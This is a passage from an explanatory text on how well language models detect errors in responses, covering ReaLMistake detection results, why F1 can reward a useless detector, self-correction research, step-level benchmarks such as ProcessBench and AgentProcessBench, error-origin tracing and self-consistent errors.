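People who use a model rarely have a reference answer, so an automatic detector has to judge the response without one. ReaLMistake tested how well LLMs could do this in early 2024. The models it tested are now far out of date, but the results show why error detection is hard to measure.

### The detection experiment on ReaLMistake

Kamoi and colleagues had 12 models judge the benchmark's 900 responses. Five of the models were commercial, including two versions of GPT-4, and seven were open. Each model received the original prompt and the response, then wrote an explanation followed by a verdict. The researchers used the same four detection prompts for every task and averaged the results.

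The table gives precision and then recall for three of the detectors and the human annotators on the responses that GPT-4-0613 wrote:

| Detector | Maths problems | Checking claims | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 88.9%, 59.5% | 95.0%, 11.9% | 88.2%, 12.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.9%, 35.9% | 78.2%, 38.6% | 74.9%, 26.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.0%, 75.3% | 62.4%, 83.2% | 65.2%, 79.3% |
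| Humans | 100%, 81.8% | 95.5%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 86.4% |

GPT-4-0125, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, was usually right when it flagged a response as wrong. But it found only about 12% of the wrong responses on two of the tasks, while people found 86% to 96%.

GPT-4-0125 did much better on Llama 2's responses, with a recall of 54.8% for claims and 62.1% for questions. Llama 2's errors may not have been more obvious in general, since Claude 3 Opus found a smaller fraction of them than of GPT-4's on the same two tasks. The two versions of GPT-4 may have misread text in the same ways and learned the same false information, which would cause the newer one to miss the older one's mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues did not test this.

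A correct verdict could also come with a bad explanation. In the circular-track problem, GPT-4 had correctly worked out that Marla runs 32 kilometres but had ignored several requirements. GPT-4-0125 flagged the response for not rounding to a whole number and overlooked the missing relative speed. Llama 2 70B flagged it for a nonexistent miscalculation and gave 3.2 kilometres as the right answer. The experiment's scores count both verdicts as successes, but using Llama 2's explanation to fix the response would have replaced a correct distance with a wrong one.

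### How F1 can reward a useless detector

Judged by F1, Llama 2 70B was far better than GPT-4-0125 at finding errors in claim checking. The underlying numbers suggest otherwise. GPT-4 got 88 of these 140 responses wrong and 52 right, and the detectors' average precision and recall imply roughly the following:

| | GPT-4-0125 | Llama 2 70B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses flagged (of 88) | 10 | 73 | 88 |
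| Correct responses flagged (of 52) | 1 | 44 | 52 |
| F1 | 20.8 | 69.9 | 77.2 |

Llama 2 70B flagged about 83% of the wrong responses and 85% of the correct ones, so its verdict gave no useful information about which were which. Its F1 was high because most of the responses were wrong. If a detector flags everything, its recall is 100% and its precision equals the error rate *e*, so

F1 = 2*e* / (1 + *e*).

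On GPT-4's responses, *e* was 62% to 63%, which gives an F1 of about 77. None of the 12 detectors reached that score on any of the three tasks. Kamoi and colleagues compared the detectors with a weaker baseline, which scored 62 to 63 by flagging responses at random at the same rate as errors occurred.

GPT-4-0125 had a low F1 and was not a good detector either. It could have warned a user about a few bad responses, but the lack of a warning would have been little evidence that a response was correct. In claim checking, about 78 of the roughly 129 responses it passed were wrong.

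### Votes, instructions and the order of the options

Kamoi and colleagues tried three common ways to improve detection, none of which helped consistently.

In the first test, three detectors judged 50 of GPT-4's responses per task five times each, and the majority verdict was used. With voting, the number of errors GPT-4-0125 found rose from 19 to 22 out of 29 in maths and from four to five out of 31 in claim checking, but fell from four to three out of 28 for the questions. The improvement in maths might be real, but voting made little difference on the tasks with the lowest recall.

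Next, they took a majority vote of three open models' verdicts on all four prompts. The vote found only 17% to 28% of the errors in GPT-4's responses. Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B missed most errors, and together they could outvote Llama 2 70B.

The researchers also gave the detector written steps, including checking each requirement and explaining the result. With these steps, Claude 3 Opus found 19.5 percentage points more of GPT-4's faulty responses in maths but 31.8 points fewer in claim checking.

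Small changes to the detection prompt had large effects, mostly on weaker models. Asking a detector to "detect errors" raised average recall by 16.9 points compared with asking whether the response was valid. Swapping the order of the two possible verdicts changed recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with the other.

The paper contradicts itself on which order is better. The main text says recall was higher with "error" first, but the appendix attributes the higher recall to putting "no error" first. Both call the better version "Type B", and the printed Type B prompts put "no error" first, which supports the appendix. However, the appendix also describes the higher recall as "more errors are missed", when higher recall means fewer errors are missed.

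### When models could correct themselves

A detector's verdict can also be the starting point for a correction. In a typical self-correction system, a model writes a response, produces feedback on it and then revises it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research on such systems published up to May 2024. Earlier papers had often asked simply whether models can correct themselves, and the survey splits this into three questions:

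- Can a model improve its best initial response using only its own abilities?
- Can it improve that response with outside information, such as search results, the output of a program or further training?
- Is the final response better than what other methods would produce, such as a majority vote over several responses?

A fair test of self-correction starts from the model's best first attempt, because a poor one is easy to improve. Self-Refine used flawed instructions or examples for the first attempt and good ones only for the revision. Other researchers asked a model to remove harmful content from a response, but hadn't told it to avoid such content when it wrote the response.

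Some experiments also relied on information that a real user would not have. The RCI method used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so it never revised a response that was already right. In practice, a model that revises everything can turn right answers into wrong ones. If it fixes 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, a model that starts with 80% accuracy will end with

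0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

After setting such experiments aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks when simply prompted for feedback on their own responses. The weak point was the feedback, since models could usually revise a response well when given accurate feedback from another source.

Self-correction worked when checking an answer was much easier than producing one. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, a model can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed solution with simple arithmetic.

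Outside feedback also worked when it was reliable. Running a program can reveal a bug, and a web search can contradict a false claim. But a fair test of self-correction with search must also let the model search before its first response. Otherwise, the improvement may come from access to search rather than from self-correction.

Training also helped, though many of the methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, often written by a stronger model. Developers of the strongest models do not have that source of feedback.

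### Models trained to check their own reasoning

A later addition to the survey mentions OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to recognise its mistakes and try other approaches. Many models now check their work this way before they answer. This is consistent with the survey's finding about prompting, because the ability comes from extensive training.

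In the *ReasoningFlow* study described under reasoning errors, steps that models rewrote after a check were correct more often than the originals.

Models without such training may be able to correct errors but fail to start doing so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct the same error when it appears in a user's message and in their own output. The difference, called the self-correction blind spot, was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. "Wait" gives no information about the mistake, so these models must already have been able to correct many of the errors.

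*Self-Correction Bench* links the problem to training data that contains few examples of people or models correcting themselves. This explanation fits the success of models trained to check their work, but those models still miss some of their own errors. Asking the same model to check again may achieve little, because the remaining errors are the ones its first checks missed.

### Finding the first error

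A detector that points to the first wrong step is more useful than one that only rejects the whole response. *ProcessBench* tests whether detectors can find that step in 3,400 solutions to maths problems, written by 12 open models. Up to five experts labelled each candidate solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% because fewer than three experts agreed on the label.

The benchmark avoids the problem with F1 on ReaLMistake by defining the score differently. If a detector finds the first error in a fraction *a* of the faulty solutions and accepts a fraction *c* of the correct ones, its score is

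F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*).

A detector that flags every solution has a *c* of zero, so it scores zero. So does a detector that accepts everything.

The labels also show why checking final answers is not enough. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those for the primary-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest set, Omni-MATH. These solutions came from older models, so the rates may be lower today.

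In late 2024, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o at this task but worse than o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason. In the LSR-Ben study described under reasoning errors, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 out of 100 on ProcessBench.

Researchers also train smaller models, called process reward models, to score each step. These models still seem to depend on expensive labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the model with the best overall result on ProcessBench was trained on a large set of step labels, while one trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

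*Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 solutions by stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to difficult open-ended problems. People judged 42% of the steps to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Errors tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after several correct steps, whereas many in ProcessBench came near the start.

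### Errors in agents' actions

An agent's mistake, such as deleting a file or emailing the wrong person, may be harder to undo than an algebra error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 runs in which models searched for information, used software tools or dealt with simulated customers. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step might be a reasonable search that finds nothing. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong until the agent corrects it.

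Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as detectors. Here are results for five of them:

| Detector | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The rule for dependent steps helps explain why the scores in the first column are higher. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 12-step run and never corrects it. A detector that notices the problem only at step 5 still labels ten of the 12 steps correctly, but it places the first error at the wrong step.

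The step score of 81.6% is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every step as correct would score about 63%, according to the benchmark's published statistics. The score for first errors also includes runs with no errors, which a detector gets right by flagging nothing. Both detectors that Fan and colleagues examined in detail labelled steps as correct too often, and they did worst on neutral steps.

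The human labels are not perfect either. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, but they could see labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of the steps.

Even an imperfect detector can help choose between several attempts. On a set of research questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose from eight runs per question. Choosing a run by its predicted final result gave 56.6% accuracy, and also considering the individual steps raised this to 64.2%. Choosing a correct run whenever there was one would have given 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of only 53 questions, which would make the improvement four questions.

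### Tracing an error to its origin

The first step that looks wrong may not be where the error began. For example, a model might wrongly attribute a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle. Its advice to rest may follow sensibly from that diagnosis, and the mistake may become visible only in its later explanation of an abnormal heart test.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method called PRO for such cases. It works as follows:

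1. An LLM checks whether each part of the reasoning follows from what comes before it and supports what comes next.
2. If a part passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that passage into smaller steps and checks again.
3. The model lists up to five places where the error might have started.
4. It rewrites each of these in turn and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.
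5. It uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

The table compares PRO with GoV, which checks each part of a solution only against what comes before it, and with checking the whole solution at once. All three used DeepSeek-V3.2. The maths problems are the primary-school ones from ProcessBench, and Wang and colleagues made the faulty medical cases by inserting errors into existing reasoning.

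| Method | Maths: first error found | Maths: correct solutions accepted | Medicine: first error found | Medicine: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 80.7% | 79.3% | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| GoV | 79.7% | 95.3% | 33.8% | 59.1% |
| PRO | 80.7% | 95.3% | 42.2% | 48.9% |

In maths, PRO found two more of the 207 faulty solutions than GoV did. Its lead was larger in medicine, but it also rejected more correct reasoning. With the three other models tested, PRO found more of the medical errors than either alternative, but never more than 40% of them.

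A test with artificial sums gives clearer evidence that tracing an error backwards helps with long reasoning. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored 98.4% and GoV 99.4% on the shortest problems, but on the longest PRO scored 56.5% and GoV 46.6%.

### Errors that a model repeats

Many detectors look for uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person, at least two must be wrong. This method fails when the model gives the same wrong date every time.

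Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They recorded a model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing. In tests on science questions with Qwen2.5 and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

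The study measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. A method based on how much the sampled answers vary scored 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. The low score is expected because self-consistent errors, by definition, do not vary between samples.

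A second model can help because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to detect errors from a model's internal activity as the model processes an answer. Adding a second model's activity raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, although they had trained the program on a different set of questions.

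Thinking makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. If *n* of the answers to a problem are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

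*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

For example, if a model answers the hall problem wrongly five times, giving 160 seats three times and 190 seats twice, then *C* = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

This measure rose with thinking in all ten comparisons (both models on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase could have occurred because thinking leaves fewer and perhaps harder problems unsolved. But when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without thinking, the measure still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

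The models still made fewer errors with thinking. The proportion of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. However, agreement between repeated answers became a less reliable sign that an answer was right.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

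### How the four kinds compare

Repeated sampling and a second model's opinion can be used on any response. More reliable checks depend on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | What to check the response against | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | A program that tests the requirement | A response that meets the wording but not the purpose |
| Context error | The supplied text | An omission or a small unsupported detail |
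| Parametric knowledge error | A reliable outside source | A fact that the source lacks or gets wrong |
| Reasoning error | A recalculation, a proof checker or a judge of each step | A plausible step that causes trouble later |

Instruction-following failures are the easiest to detect when a program can test the requirement.

Context errors can be hard for a model to detect, even when the prompt contains all the evidence it needs. In claim checking, GPT-4-0125 missed 88% of GPT-4's faulty responses, while people given the same evidence missed fewer than 5%.

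A detector without search can check facts recalled from memory only against its own stored knowledge, which may contain the same mistake. The human annotators, who could use Wikipedia, found 86% of GPT-4's faulty responses to the questions, while GPT-4-0125 found 12.6%. Access to sources may explain part of the difference.

Reasoning errors vary the most in how easily they can be detected automatically. A computer can check a calculation or a formal proof exactly, but an argument in ordinary language needs a judge that can follow it. The ReaLMistake results can't be used to rank the four kinds of error by how hard they are to detect, because Kamoi and colleagues report recall for each task, and most tasks mix several kinds.

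Checking the Northgate response thoroughly would therefore require several methods: a program to count the sentences, the report to confirm the figures of 120 and 150, a calculator to confirm the 25%, and an encyclopedia to confirm that the capital is Canberra. If the response named Sydney instead, only the encyclopedia would reveal the error.
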